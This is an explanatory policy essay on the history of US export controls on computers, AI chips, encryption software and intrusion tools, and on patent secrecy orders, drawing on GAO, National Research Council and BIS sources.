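In June 1990 CoCom adopted a measure called composite theoretical performance, expressed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). To calculate it, an exporter worked out how many operations each processor could perform in a second, adjusted that figure for word length (the number of bits the processor handles at once) and combined the results for all the processors. The formula took little account of how quickly processors could exchange data and ignored software. This made it simple to apply, since an exporter could rate a machine from its specifications without running a program on it.

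GAO's *Statutory Reporting Requirements for Computers Not Fully Addressed* (1999) includes manufacturers' estimates that show how processors added up. One 550 MHz Pentium III Xeon rated 1,283 MTOPS, and each further processor in the same machine added about 1,100. A server with eight of them therefore rated:

1,283 + (7 × 1,100) = 8,983 MTOPS

Each extra processor counted for 86% of the first, even if the customer's program could not keep it busy.

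The first MTOPS limit, agreed with Japan in 1991, was 195. From 1996, American rules sorted countries into four tiers, with almost no restrictions on exports to the first and an effective ban on exports to the fourth. The table shows the limit for civilian buyers in the third tier, which included China, Russia, India and Israel. Most of the limits come from *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006).

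| Date | Limit (MTOPS) | Ordinary computing power that reached it |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 | Some workstations, by 1993 |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | Widely sold servers rated at 4,000 to 5,000, by mid-1995 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | Eight-processor Pentium servers rated at about 9,000, in 1999 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | Eight-processor Pentium servers rated at about 12,250, expected by July 2000 |
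| February 2000 | 20,000 | Clusters of ordinary machines, already at up to 70,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | The same clusters |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 32-processor Itanium servers rated at about 190,000, expected in early 2002 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | The same servers, whose rating matched the new limit |

From January 1996 to January 2002 the limit rose 27-fold, doubling about every 15 months on average. Officials left it at 7,000 for three and a half years and then raised it five times in 30 months.

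A lower limit of 2,000 MTOPS applied to military buyers in the same countries. In November 1997 Congress required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before selling any machine above that limit to any buyer in the third tier, military or civilian. Four departments could review the sale, and if any of them objected within ten days, the exporter needed a licence.

By October 1999 a single 400 MHz Motorola G4, the chip in Apple's new Power Mac desktop, rated 2,469, which was enough for the desktop to count as a high-performance computer. An American company had to notify the government before selling one to a school in Israel. President Clinton had announced in July that the notification level would rise to 6,500, but the 1997 law required a six-month wait, so the old level stayed in force until early 2000. By 2004 most new desktops rated between 6,000 and 12,000, and many would have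 needed a licence under the 1996 civilian limit.

### A test for whether a threshold makes sense

The Commerce and Defense Departments commissioned *Building on the Basics* because they needed a better way to set the performance threshold. Goodman and colleagues started from three premises, without any one of which the control is pointless or unworkable: some important security problem requires a fast computer, a country of concern is capable of working on that problem, and officials can keep that country from getting the computer.

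The premises lead to a test with two bounds:

performance that officials can no longer control < threshold ≤ performance that the security use needs

If ordinary machines are already fast enough for the security use, no number satisfies both sides.

The lower bound is the performance of the best computer that a country of concern can build for itself, or of the best one that exporting countries can't keep track of, whichever is faster. In 1995 American machines set it, because American companies were by then selling servers that outperformed most of what Russia, China and India could make. Indian engineers, for example, had built a parallel computer from commercial processors after finding foreign supercomputers expensive and subject to restrictions.

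Goodman and colleagues looked at features that make a machine hard to track, such as small size, a low starting price, sales through dealers and easy upgrades. A customer could buy a modest Silicon Graphics server, add processors without the company's help and end up with a machine that would have needed a licence if the company had sold it complete. They judged that such machines became uncontrollable about two years after launch, when a second-hand market had developed. This put the lower bound at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995.

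For the upper bound, they asked people working on American weapons and military operations for the least powerful computer that could do each job, and looked up its rating. This was often far less powerful than the computer people actually used, since engineers tend to take the fastest machine they can afford. Many jobs needed under 1,000 MTOPS, including the design of the F-22 fighter, for which McLoughlin and Fergusson say engineers used a Cray rated at 958. The study found that essentially all the basic work on nuclear weapons and codebreaking had also fallen below the lower bound. Above that bound, one group of research uses, including the development of acoustic sensors, began at about 7,000 MTOPS, and a group of military operations, such as detailed weather forecasting and defence against anti-ship missiles, began at about 10,000.

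In 1995, a threshold between roughly 4,200 and 7,000 would have passed the test, but not for long. Goodman and colleagues expected the lower bound to reach 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to exceed 16,000 before 2000, past both groups of uses. They recommended repeating the analysis at least once a year because new uses might appear at higher performance levels.

Officials set the civilian limit at 7,000 in January 1996, at the top of the range. They set the military limit at 2,000, well below what was controllable according to the study, and could not explain to GAO how they chose that figure.

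### What the auditors found

GAO's *Information on the Decision to Revise High Performance Computer Controls* (1998) criticised both the officials and the study by Goodman and colleagues, which had called machines uncontrollable without measuring how many leaked to countries of concern or what it would cost to stop them. Companies' estimates of how many units they could track ranged from about 200 to several thousand, leaving a lot of room for judgement. The study had also examined American military uses, although the government had asked what other countries could do with the machines. Its principal author told GAO that the government didn't collect good enough data to answer that question.

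GAO also found that countries in the third tier could not readily get computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers without restrictions. This conflicts with the study less than it seems to, because GAO asked whether a foreign company would sell a comparable machine, while Goodman and colleagues asked whether anyone could keep track of American ones. A Chinese institute with no Japanese or German alternative to a Silicon Graphics server might still have been able to buy that server second-hand. Without figures on leakage, nobody could say how often that happened.

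The higher limits reduced the number of licences from 395 in fiscal 1995 to 42 in 1997, but this meant exporters had to work out for themselves whether a buyer was civilian or military, sometimes without information that only the government had. After the change, a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory illegally obtained 17 American computers. In July 1998 an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to export violations and was fined $8.5 million.

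*High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (Goodman, Wolcott and Homer, 1998) repeated the researchers' earlier analysis and concluded that controls on hardware were still viable but much weaker than before. Fast computers had plenty of military uses, but it had become hard to find one that was extremely important, that a country of concern would probably pursue effectively, and that would be severely held back without computers above a controllable level of performance. The Commerce Department said events had confirmed the 1995 study's forecast that machines above 2,000 MTOPS would be widely available by 1997. That was an easy forecast, because the same study considered machines twice as fast to be uncontrollable already in 1995.

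When President Clinton raised the limits in July 1999, the upper bound played almost no part in the reasoning. The White House told Congress that the armed forces used computers of every speed in virtually all their work, so no limit could separate military machines from harmless ones. It instead based the new limits on what was widely available. Officials told GAO that they chose 12,300 MTOPS to match an eight-processor server that would use an Intel chip due in mid-2000.

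GAO objected that no law or regulation defined "widely available" or "uncontrollable". The Pentagon said companies would produce four- and eight-processor machines in the millions, but an industry study it had itself used predicted sales of fewer than 200,000 eight-processor machines in 2000. Customers who wanted to add processors to these machines had to go back to the manufacturer. By the criteria of the 1995 study, an eight-processor server might still have been controllable.

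The White House had a reasonable point about military uses, because its critics could not name a safe speed either. But a limit that follows the market will keep rising even if an important use lies just above it. The 1998 study found submarine design work that ran at 8,000 to 9,000 MTOPS and simulations of turbulence around aircraft that ran at 15,500 to 17,500. The limit passed the submarine work in July 1999 and the turbulence simulations in February 2000. The law required the president to assess what such uses would mean for national security, but GAO found that the 1999 report to Congress discussed the health of the American computer industry instead.

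### How clusters defeated the measure

The limits applied to each machine separately. In late 2000, when the limit was 28,000 MTOPS, a buyer in China could have ordered ten servers rated at 7,000 MTOPS each without a licence and connected them into a cluster with a combined rating of about 70,000.

A cluster rated at 70,000 was often less useful than a single machine with the same rating, because the networks that linked workstations were typically 10 to 100 times worse at moving data than the connections inside a supercomputer. The difference matters little in image analysis, where each computer can work on its own part of the picture, but a great deal in weather forecasting, where the computer simulating one patch of sky constantly needs results from those simulating the patches around it. Goodman and colleagues largely left clusters out of their lower bound in 1995 because of this limitation,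 but warned that the technology was improving quickly.

Five years later, GAO's *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000) reported that engineers had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts. The Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, said in an analysis that ignoring clusters led to "a false sense of security". An Indian computing centre that the Commerce Department had listed as a proliferation risk was advertising a system made of clustered workstations. Officials at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, said people around the world knew how to build clusters, although running them was harder. Without a manufacturer's software, operators had to schedule hundreds of jobs and move the data by hand.

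Advisers to the Commerce Department examined three other ways to measure performance, and none would have solved the problem. A better formula could have rated each server more accurately, but it would not have covered the faster computer a buyer could build by connecting servers sold separately. Export controls could also have covered the network equipment, but much of it was cheap and available from other countries.

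GAO, CSIS and the Defense Science Board all recommended abandoning MTOPS. Its defenders replied that an imperfect measure was better than none and gave a common way to classify machines. In January 2001 President Clinton said he supported ending the controls on high-performance computers, but he kept them because the 1997 law required it. A year later the Bush administration raised the limit to 190,000 MTOPS. According to IT World Canada, the administration supported the increase partly with evidence that countries could match a supercomputer by clustering small machines, and GAO concluded that the change was "not adequately justified". The evidence about clusters was sound, but it gave reason to doubt any limit on single machines, including the new one.

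### Adjusted peak performance

In April 2006 the United States replaced composite theoretical performance with a formula that Wassenaar members had agreed the previous December. BIS's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) set new limits in terms of adjusted peak performance (APP), measured in weighted teraflops:

APP = (W₁ × R₁) + (W₂ × R₂) + … + (Wₙ × Rₙ)

R is a processor's peak rate of floating-point additions and multiplications on numbers of 64 bits or more, in trillions per second. W is a weight of 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers, and 0.3 for all other processors.

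A hypothetical server has 16 ordinary processors. Each processor runs at 2.5 billion cycles a second and completes four 64-bit operations per cycle, so each has a peak rate of 10 billion operations a second, or 0.01 teraflops.

APP = 16 × 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.048 weighted teraflops

If the server had 16 vector processors with the same peak rate, its APP would be three times as high, at 0.144. The weights therefore concentrated the control on specialised supercomputers and allowed machines built from off-the-shelf processors a higher peak performance before they reached the limit. But a buyer could still link several servers that each fell below the limit. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the White House had again not fully met the reporting requirements of the 1997 law.

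In August 2026 companies applying for a licence to export a computer still generally had to state its APP, according to the copy of the rules published by CustomsMobile. The APP formula leaves out operations on shorter numbers, including the numbers of 16 bits or fewer that developers use to train most AI models, so a chip that is excellent for AI can get a modest score.

### From computers to AI chips

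On 7 October 2022 BIS introduced controls on advanced chips for China, with a measure better suited to AI. It later took the name total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each operation

Nvidia's A100, then one of the most widely used chips for training AI models, can perform 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Its score is 312 × 16 = 4,992, just over the limit of 4,800. Chips usually work faster on shorter numbers, and multiplying by the number of bits offsets this, so a chip that runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers gets the same score for both.

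The 2022 rule covered only chips that could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, according to Arent Fox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022). This second condition was sensible because developers train large models on thousands of chips that have to keep sharing results, and the MTOPS formula had largely ignored the connections between chips. But an exporter needed a licence only if a chip met both conditions, so a company could avoid the rule by changing a chip to fall below just one of the thresholds.

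Nvidia did this with the A800, a version of the A100 for Chinese customers. The A800 had the same processing speed and still scored 4,992, but Nvidia cut the transfer rate from 600 gigabytes a second to 400, which allowed it to sell the chip in China without a licence. The H800 was a similar version of Nvidia's next chip, the H100. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that designing chips below the limits was legal, and that BIS believed such chips could "provide nearly comparable AI model training capability".

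BIS removed the transfer condition in October 2023, so a chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needed a licence however slowly it exchanged data. BIS also added a measure called performance density, which is a chip's TPP divided by its area in square millimetres. Without it, buyers might have got around the limit by "simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips" (quoted in Squire Patton Boggs, 2023). Clusters of servers had posed the same problem for earlier limits.

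Export Compliance Daily gives the new limits, which BIS divided between two entries:

| Entry | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

Suppose a company has a chip of 800 square millimetres that scores 4,992 and so has a density of 6.24. If the company splits the design into three chips, each scores 1,664, below the old limit. But each also has a third of the area, so the density is still 6.24 and the chips still need a licence. If the company splits the design into four, each chip scores 1,248 and falls outside both entries. The customer would then have to connect four times as many chips, which costs money and slows the work down.

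A company could also stay just below the limits without shrinking its chips. A chip that scored 2,390 with a density of 3.1 would not meet the criteria in any row of the table. Nvidia designed the H20, its next chip for China, to stay below the limits in this way.

The revision also affected customers who probably worried BIS less. Without the transfer condition, the limit of 4,800 covered the RTX 4090, a graphics card Nvidia sold for playing video games. As with the Apple desktop in 1999, a consumer product had reached a controlled level of performance.

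BIS did try to control clusters directly in 2022, when it restricted exports for use in supercomputers. The rules, as quoted by KPMG, define a supercomputer as a system that can perform at least 100 million billion 64-bit operations a second, or twice as many at 32 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet (the volume of a hall 65 feet by 64 with a ten-foot ceiling). All the equipment in that space counts together, even if it arrived in separate orders. A builder could avoid the definition by spreading the equipment over more space, though longer connections would make the system slower. Officials would also have to find out what a customer was building, which is much harder than reading a chip's specifications.

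### Keeping the number up to date

The limits on computers and on AI chips both needed frequent revision, but delays had different effects. Limits on computers became too strict as ordinary machines improved, so companies needed permission to sell common products until officials raised the limits. The chip rule that took effect on 21 October 2022 was too loose, and the revised version did not take effect until 17 November 2023. For almost 13 months, Nvidia could sell China chips that BIS considered nearly as good for training as the ones it had restricted.

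International agreement can add to the delay. In December 2009, Wassenaar members agreed to raise the APP limit for computers, but the president did not send Congress the required report until February 2011, according to Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*. Complicated limits also take time to get right. BIS published corrections to the 2023 chip rules in April 2024 and corrected the chip entry again in February 2025, after another revision.

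An appendix to the National Academies' 1991 study of export controls had already called fixed limits for supercomputers obsolete and suggested indexing them instead. An indexed limit might, for example, require a licence for any computer faster than the median machine on the Top500, a public list of the world's most powerful supercomputers. This would have worked fairly well in the mid-1990s. Goodman and colleagues projected that the median and their lower bound would rise together for at least two years.

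Indexing would have spared exporters the long wait at 7,000 MTOPS, and Congress would not have had to review every increase. But it would have tied the limit only to the median speed, not to what computers of that speed could be used for. As the median rose, the limit would have passed the speeds needed for submarine design and then for simulating turbulence, as it did when presidents raised it. To know whether that mattered, officials would still have needed to find out which countries could do the same work, and in 1998 the government was not collecting the data.

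## Controls on software: encryption and hacking tools

A buyer who got around the limits on computers still had to obtain the machines and connect them. Software is easier to get, because anyone with one copy can make more. The United States has nevertheless tried to control two kinds: encryption programs, which scramble messages so that only someone with the right key can read them, and tools for breaking into other people's computers.

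### Encryption as a munition

For decades after the Second World War, governments and armed forces bought almost all cryptographic equipment, and the United States controlled it as a munition. By the 1990s banks, software companies and email users wanted encryption too, but the United States still listed strong encryption for private messages as a munition, and exporting it generally required a licence from the State Department.

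A munitions licence was harder to get than a dual-use one. The National Research Council reviewed the policy for Congress in *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). It found that the State Department had no deadline for deciding on a munitions licence, could refuse one on very general grounds and did not have to consider whether the customer could buy something similar elsewhere. Exporters could not challenge a refusal in court. The Commerce Department had 120 days to decide on a dual-use export and needed specific grounds to refuse it.

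Officials wanted to delay the spread of strong encryption because American intelligence agencies relied on reading foreign communications. Licensing also let officials find out how new products worked and influence their design. They made exceptions for encryption that protected only bank transactions, and for software that checked a user's identity without hiding any messages. But until early 1996, an American who took an encryption program on a business trip abroad needed a temporary export licence. The Clinton administration had promised two years earlier to drop that requirement.

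### The 40-bit limit

In 1992 the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, made a deal with the Commerce Department and the software company RSA Data Security. Products could get faster export approval if they used one of two RSA encryption methods with a key of no more than 40 bits (Diffie and Landau, 2005, *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*).

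A key is a string of ones and zeros. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, and an eavesdropper who knows the method can try them one by one. Each extra bit doubles the work. In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) found a 40-bit key in eight days with a single $83,000 computer, which tested about 830,000 keys a second. At that speed, trying every possible key would take:

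| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 15 days |
| 56 bits | 72,000 trillion | About 2,750 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | About 10²⁵ years |

The Data Encryption Standard (DES) used 56-bit keys. The government had adopted it in 1977 to protect its own sensitive but unclassified information.

The National Research Council could find no analysis behind the 40-bit figure and thought it was probably a political compromise. Diffie and Landau doubt that it pleased either side. In 1992 a personal computer could break a 40-bit key in about a month, so such encryption could not protect a company's product plans for long. But intelligence agencies had to decide in a fraction of a second whether an intercepted message was worth recording, and even weak encryption would have made that much harder if a few per cent of the world's messages had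 used it.

Limits on computers stopped making sense once ordinary machines were fast enough for the important military uses. Limits on key length stopped making sense as soon as businesses began to need encryption, because a bank moving a billion dollars needs the same protection as an army sending a top-secret message.

### Weaker encryption at home

American law did not limit the encryption people could use inside the United States, but export controls still weakened it. Netscape sold a boxed version of its web browser that could use 128-bit keys. Foreigners could get the version it offered for download, so Netscape limited that version's encryption to what the rules let it export easily. Far more Americans used the download version because it was easier to get. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 worldwide with a 40-bit encryption module. American customers could replace the module, but the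 National Research Council expected that many would not bother.

American information technology companies made about half their sales abroad, so many settled for a single version of their products with encryption weak enough to export. The extra programming for a stronger American version was fairly cheap, but companies would also have had to market and support two products, and foreign customers would have known they were getting the worse one.

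The FBI, which wanted to keep its ability to wiretap, acknowledged to the council that export controls "may well have slowed" encryption sales in the United States. Diffie and Landau argue that officials came to use the controls at least as much for their effect at home as for their effect abroad.

### Foreign products and lost sales

Critics of the controls said foreigners could already get good encryption elsewhere. Trusted Information Systems, an American security company, had counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide by March 1996, including American ones. The company relied heavily on brochures and had obtained fewer than a tenth of the products they described. When the National Research Council looked at some of the foreign brochures and manuals, it found serious weaknesses in the products. One British program accepted a one-character key. The council had no reason to think American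 products of the same kind were better on average.

These were mostly separate security programs, which people had to find, install and remember to use. In a study, the Commerce Department and the NSA found no foreign general-purpose software with encryption built in. Both agencies had a stake in the controls, but the council also thought that very few foreign companies offered such products. Their scarcity mattered more than the length of the list, because people are much more likely to use encryption if it comes with a program they already want.

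Estimates of the cost to American companies came mainly from their own trade groups, which were campaigning for looser controls:

| Trade group | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Software Publishers Association | $160 million in known losses in 1993, citing another organisation's survey |
| Business Software Alliance | $6 billion to $9 billion of revenue at risk, as of 1993 |
| Computer Systems Policy Project | $3 billion to $6 billion of encryption sales at risk in 2000, plus $30 billion to $60 billion of related computer systems |

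The lowest figure counts losses that companies already knew about, while the highest includes whole computer systems that customers might not buy without strong encryption. There was no obviously right way to count these losses. For example, customers bought Lotus Notes to work with colleagues, but the product would not have been viable without encryption. If Lotus lost a sale because of the controls, the loss could be counted as the whole price or just the small part that paid for the encryption.

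National security officials thought the industry figures were far too high and said they approved nearly all applications. Companies replied that they did not apply when officials had told them informally that a product would be rejected. CoCom's low rejection rate was misleading for the same reason. The National Research Council could not estimate the affected market to within a factor of 100. It put the minimum at a few hundred million dollars a year and expected the figure to grow.

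### What the delay achieved

The council still concluded that the controls had slowed the spread of encryption worldwide. American companies made more than half of global information technology sales, the controls clearly limited what they could sell abroad, and few foreign companies offered a good substitute. Intelligence officials accepted that encryption would eventually spread, but in the meantime they could read messages that stronger products would have hidden. Supporters of the controls pointed out that a significant share of the traffic intercepted worldwide was still unencrypted.

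It is hard to say how much of this the controls caused. Few Americans used encryption either, although they were free to, which suggests many people found it inconvenient or saw no need for it. But Americans are a poor comparison group, because the controls had also weakened the products sold to them. The National Research Council thought lack of interest and export controls were probably both responsible.

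The controls did little against the best-equipped targets. Major powers designed their own encryption, and some foreign targets already used systems that were practically unbreakable. The intelligence gains therefore probably came mostly from smaller governments, companies and individuals that relied on commercial products.

Diffie and Landau judge that the policy succeeded for 40 of its 50 years. Their judgment carries some weight because they opposed the controls. Diffie co-invented public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate securely without first sharing a secret key, and both worked for Sun Microsystems, a computer company with customers abroad.

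### Source code as speech

The internet made it unclear what counted as an export. If an American posted a program on a website and someone in Germany downloaded it, either the posting or the download could have been the export, and the National Research Council found no formal document that settled the question. A 1994 State Department letter suggested two ways to post encryption software legally. The owner could block computers outside the United States and Canada, or put the software in a folder whose name changed every few minutes, with a notice that it was only for American and Canadian use.

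Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer, wrote an email encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), which used keys far longer than the export rules allowed. A federal grand jury investigated for more than a year before dropping the case without explanation. MIT Press published the program's source code as a book, in a typeface that computers could easily scan, and the government did not try to stop it.

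Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, challenged the rules in court. The rules covered encryption but not one-way hash functions, which turn data into a short output from which nobody can practically recover the original. Bernstein thought this distinction was absurd because it was easy to build an encryption system around a hash function, and he wrote Snuffle, a program of less than four pages, to show how. The State Department said he needed a licence to export the program, a paper describing it or a set of instructions in plain English. It dropped its claim over the paper only after he sued.

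Bernstein won in the district court and then, by two votes to one, in the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court. The majority in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999) held that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. Requiring a licence before publication was therefore a prior restraint on speech, which American courts allow only with strict safeguards. The majority found these safeguards missing because officials had almost unlimited discretion, an application referred to the president could wait indefinitely, and no court could review a refusal.

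The majority stressed that their ruling was narrow. They did not hold that all software is speech, and they gave no opinion on object code. The dissenting judge, Thomas Nelson, argued that most people who export encryption source code want to make a computer do something, so exporting it is closer to conduct than to speech. The government controlled source code on a floppy disk but not the same text on paper, and Nelson took this as evidence that the government was not trying to suppress ideas. The majority replied that a text does not lose its protection just because it is also useful.

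The Ninth Circuit withdrew the ruling so that more judges could rehear the case. Before the rehearing, the government relaxed its rules and persuaded the court that there was nothing left to decide. The case therefore set no precedent for later arguments that an AI model's weights are speech.

### How the controls ended

The National Research Council had recommended in 1996 letting companies export DES products easily. Its panel of 16 experts included many former officials, and 13 members had received security clearances, so the administration could not easily claim that they misunderstood what intelligence agencies needed. But officials preferred encryption they could unlock. In 1993 they had proposed Clipper, an 80-bit system for which federal agencies would hold copies of the keys. Few customers wanted it, and officials then offered easier exports to companies that promised to develop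 "key recovery", another way for the authorities to get a key.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| Late 1996 | The Commerce Department takes over most encryption exports; companies that promise key recovery can export 56-bit products for two years |
| September 1998 | Companies can export 56-bit products more freely without that promise |
| January 2000 | Key length stops being a major factor, and most retail products need only a single review |
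| July 2000 | The United States drops licences for exports to the European Union and several other countries |

By the time 56-bit products were easier to export, customers wanted 128 bits, which seemed to cost no more. Open-source software was also becoming common. Loose groups of programmers in many countries wrote it, so there was often no single company to license. Foreign programmers could also add encryption to an American operating system that was exported without it. The armed forces wanted to save money by buying commercial software, and they needed it to be secure.

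Diffie and Landau also describe political pressure. In 1999 a bill to loosen the controls had passed five House committees when the administration announced that it would make similar changes itself, which let it keep control of the rules. Vice President Al Gore, who made the announcement, was running for president and needed support in Silicon Valley. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, the administration announced that the final rules would allow exports of encryption of any key length to most users after a technical review, except in countries that the government linked to terrorism.

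The US government had hoped other countries would keep similar controls. In 1998 it persuaded Wassenaar members to exempt from export controls only mass-market encryption of up to 64 bits. But reports about ECHELON, an American-led surveillance network, led many Europeans to suspect the United States of commercial spying, and European governments became keener on strong encryption. In June 2000 the EU ended controls on encryption exports among its members and close partners. The United States matched the change a month later.

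American officials kept some restrictions on sales to foreign governments and on products for large communications networks, the main targets of American eavesdropping. After eight years of trying to separate civilian from military encryption by key length, they based the controls mostly on who the customer was and how the product was sold.

### What the export versions left behind

Web software of the 1990s included weak "export-grade" settings to comply with the American rules. Many server operators still allowed these settings long after the rules had changed, to stay compatible with older software (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, 2019).

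In March 2015 researchers announced a flaw called FREAK, which could expose users of some browsers to eavesdropping on sites that accepted export-grade encryption. Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) found that 36.7% of secure web servers with certificates that browsers trusted still accepted this encryption, as did 9.6% of secure servers at the million most popular web domains. Two months later Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2015) announced a related flaw, Logjam, which initially affected 8.4% of the top million domains.

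These figures count exposed sites, whether or not anyone had attacked them. Many operators acted quickly, and the share of trusted servers exposed to FREAK later fell to 6.5%. In March 2016, CIO's *Latest attack against TLS shows the pitfalls of intentionally weakening encryption* reported DROWN, the third such flaw in less than a year, and blamed weaknesses that the US government had required two decades earlier. Operators were slower to fix DROWN, and Threatpost reported later that year that the estimated share of affected servers had fallen from 33% to 16%.

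Browser makers and website operators share the blame, since they had 15 years to remove the old settings. But those settings existed only because the government had made exporters weaken their products. None of the trade groups' estimates from the 1990s accounted for this harm.

### Intrusion software

The second attempt to control software began with spyware. During the Arab Spring, activists found that repressive governments were using Western surveillance tools against dissidents. Lawfare's *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* reports that campaigners pressed the British government to restrict sales of these tools, and human rights groups sued a French company over equipment it had supplied to Libya. Britain and France took up the issue, and Wassenaar members agreed on a new control in December 2013.

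The Wassenaar Arrangement defined "intrusion software" as programs designed to avoid detection or defeat a device's protections, in order to take data or make the device follow outside instructions. According to Wiggin and Dana's *United States to Renegotiate Controls on Intrusion Software*, members controlled the equipment, software and technology for creating, delivering, operating or communicating with these programs, but not the programs themselves. A company that sold a system for operating such programs to a secret police force would therefore be exporting a listed item, but a victim who carried an infected phone across a border would not.

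But people who defend computers use many of the same techniques as attackers. Suppose a researcher in Texas finds a flaw in a German company's phones. To prove the flaw is serious, the researcher writes a program that gets past the phone's protections and prepares notes on how it works. Those notes could count as technology for developing intrusion software, and the researcher might need a licence to send them to the company that has to fix the flaw. A security firm could face the same problem if a foreign bank hired it to test the bank's defences.

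The Bureau of Industry and Security (2015) published a draft rule that May to apply the entry in the United States. Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Broad New Licensing Requirements for Exports Involving Cybersecurity Technology* (2015) advised companies to work out which of their security products the rule would cover, and gave 20 July as the deadline for comments. Industry and members of Congress objected strongly, and the bureau withdrew the draft. Alston & Bird's *Administration to Seek to Renegotiate Controversial Cybersecurity Export Control* reported that the State Department then sought to change the entry, which it had agreed to in 2013.

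In 2017 Wassenaar members revised the entry and added exemptions for research on security flaws. BIS issued a narrower rule in October 2021, almost eight years after the original agreement. The rule let companies send most of the listed tools to most countries without a licence, but placed tighter limits on sales to certain governments.

There is little public evidence on whether these controls reduced spyware sales. The American delay might allow a comparison, because for several years companies in countries that had adopted the entry faced a control that American companies did not. But researchers would need sales figures, which spyware companies and their government customers have good reason to keep secret. The number of refused licences would not show whether sales fell, because a company could make the same sale from a more lenient member country or from one outside Wassenaar.

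### Files, services and people

Export controls work differently on a file, a hosted service and a skilled person. A file is the hardest to control once it has left the country. The National Research Council noted that a disk holding encryption software looks like any other, and that one copy taken abroad can supply any number of users. The governments that most worried American intelligence agencies were also the most likely to pirate software. The encryption controls had most of their effect earlier, when large American companies decided what to build into their products. They had much less influence over volunteers who gave their programs away.

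A company that runs software on its own computers and sells access has more control, because it keeps the only copy, can check its customers and can cut them off. A spyware seller can have some of this control even when the customer installs the tool, because the tool may stop working when a phone maker fixes the flaw it depends on. The customer then needs the seller's help again, and a government can block that help by withdrawing the export licence. A control on a hosted service can therefore be useful even after the first sale, although the customer may find another supplier.

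Skilled people can take knowledge abroad in their heads. Officials had few ways to prevent this apart from secrecy, which the government had tried to impose on some cryptographers. The munitions rules were so vague that researchers could not tell whether they needed a licence to teach cryptography to foreign students or discuss it with a foreigner present. The government generally did not enforce these rules. One company told the council that they made little sense, because foreign employees took uncontrolled knowledge home anyway.

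Companies could also pay skilled people who were already abroad. In 1996 RSA, whose encryption methods the 40-bit deal covered, announced a partnership with the Chinese government to fund government scientists developing new encryption software. The National Research Council thought this software might be stronger than the products American companies could easily export.

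## Secrecy orders and restrictions on research

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the US government can impose a secrecy order that bars an inventor from publishing an invention or selling it domestically, even if the inventor has never taken government money. Export controls usually leave inventors free to do both.

### How a secrecy order works

The process starts with a patent application, which patent office staff compare with a list of sensitive technologies. The current criteria are unpublished, according to the Federation of American Scientists, but a 1971 document has become public. *Do patents enable disclosure?* (De Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri, 2024) notes that officials were then considering restrictions on solar generators, computer-aided design and fast ways of printing photographs.

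If a patent application looks sensitive, the office shows it to the agencies concerned, such as the Navy or the Department of Energy. If the head of an agency concludes that publication would harm national security, the commissioner for patents must issue a secrecy order (Federal Register notice, 2025). IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners' Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025) quotes a former commissioner who said the secrecy work involved only a few dozen of the office's 10,000 or so employees.

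Orders vary in strictness. The mildest type covers information that export rules already restrict and lets the inventor apply for patents in certain friendly countries. Another covers classified information, which the holder may share with people who have the right clearance. The strictest forbids disclosure to anyone without the commissioner's consent. An inventor who breaks an order can lose the patent and face a fine and up to two years in prison.

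Each order lasts a year, but agencies can renew orders indefinitely and renew most of them. Inventors can appeal to the Commerce Department and claim compensation. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*, which reproduces the patent office's counts, 6,471 orders were in force at the end of fiscal 2024. The office imposed 356 new orders that year, up from 45 in fiscal 2020, and almost half came from the Navy. The video *Your patent sucks* puts the total for fiscal 2025 at 6,543, a net increase of 72, so the 2024 surge may have been temporary.

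Most secrecy orders cover inventions that the government helped pay for, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2016). Their owners often have a government customer even if they can't sell to anyone else, while private inventors may have no customer. The patent office issued 25 orders on private inventors, which it calls "John Doe" orders, in fiscal 2023 and none in 2024.

Secrecy orders are open to the same objection as the encryption licences that Daniel Bernstein challenged, which is that they restrain speech in advance. Few inventors have contested the orders on constitutional grounds, and none has won. One obstacle is that the government may lift an order before a court hears the inventor's free-speech argument, which can end the case. A law review note, *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* (2026), proposes letting inventors keep their right to sue after an order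 is lifted.

### The secrecy orders of the Second World War

The best evidence on what secrecy orders do comes from the Second World War, when the patent office imposed more than 11,000 of them, or about one for every 25 applications. Between 2005 and 2015 it imposed about one for every 5,000. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) traced what happened to the wartime inventions and to the companies that made them.

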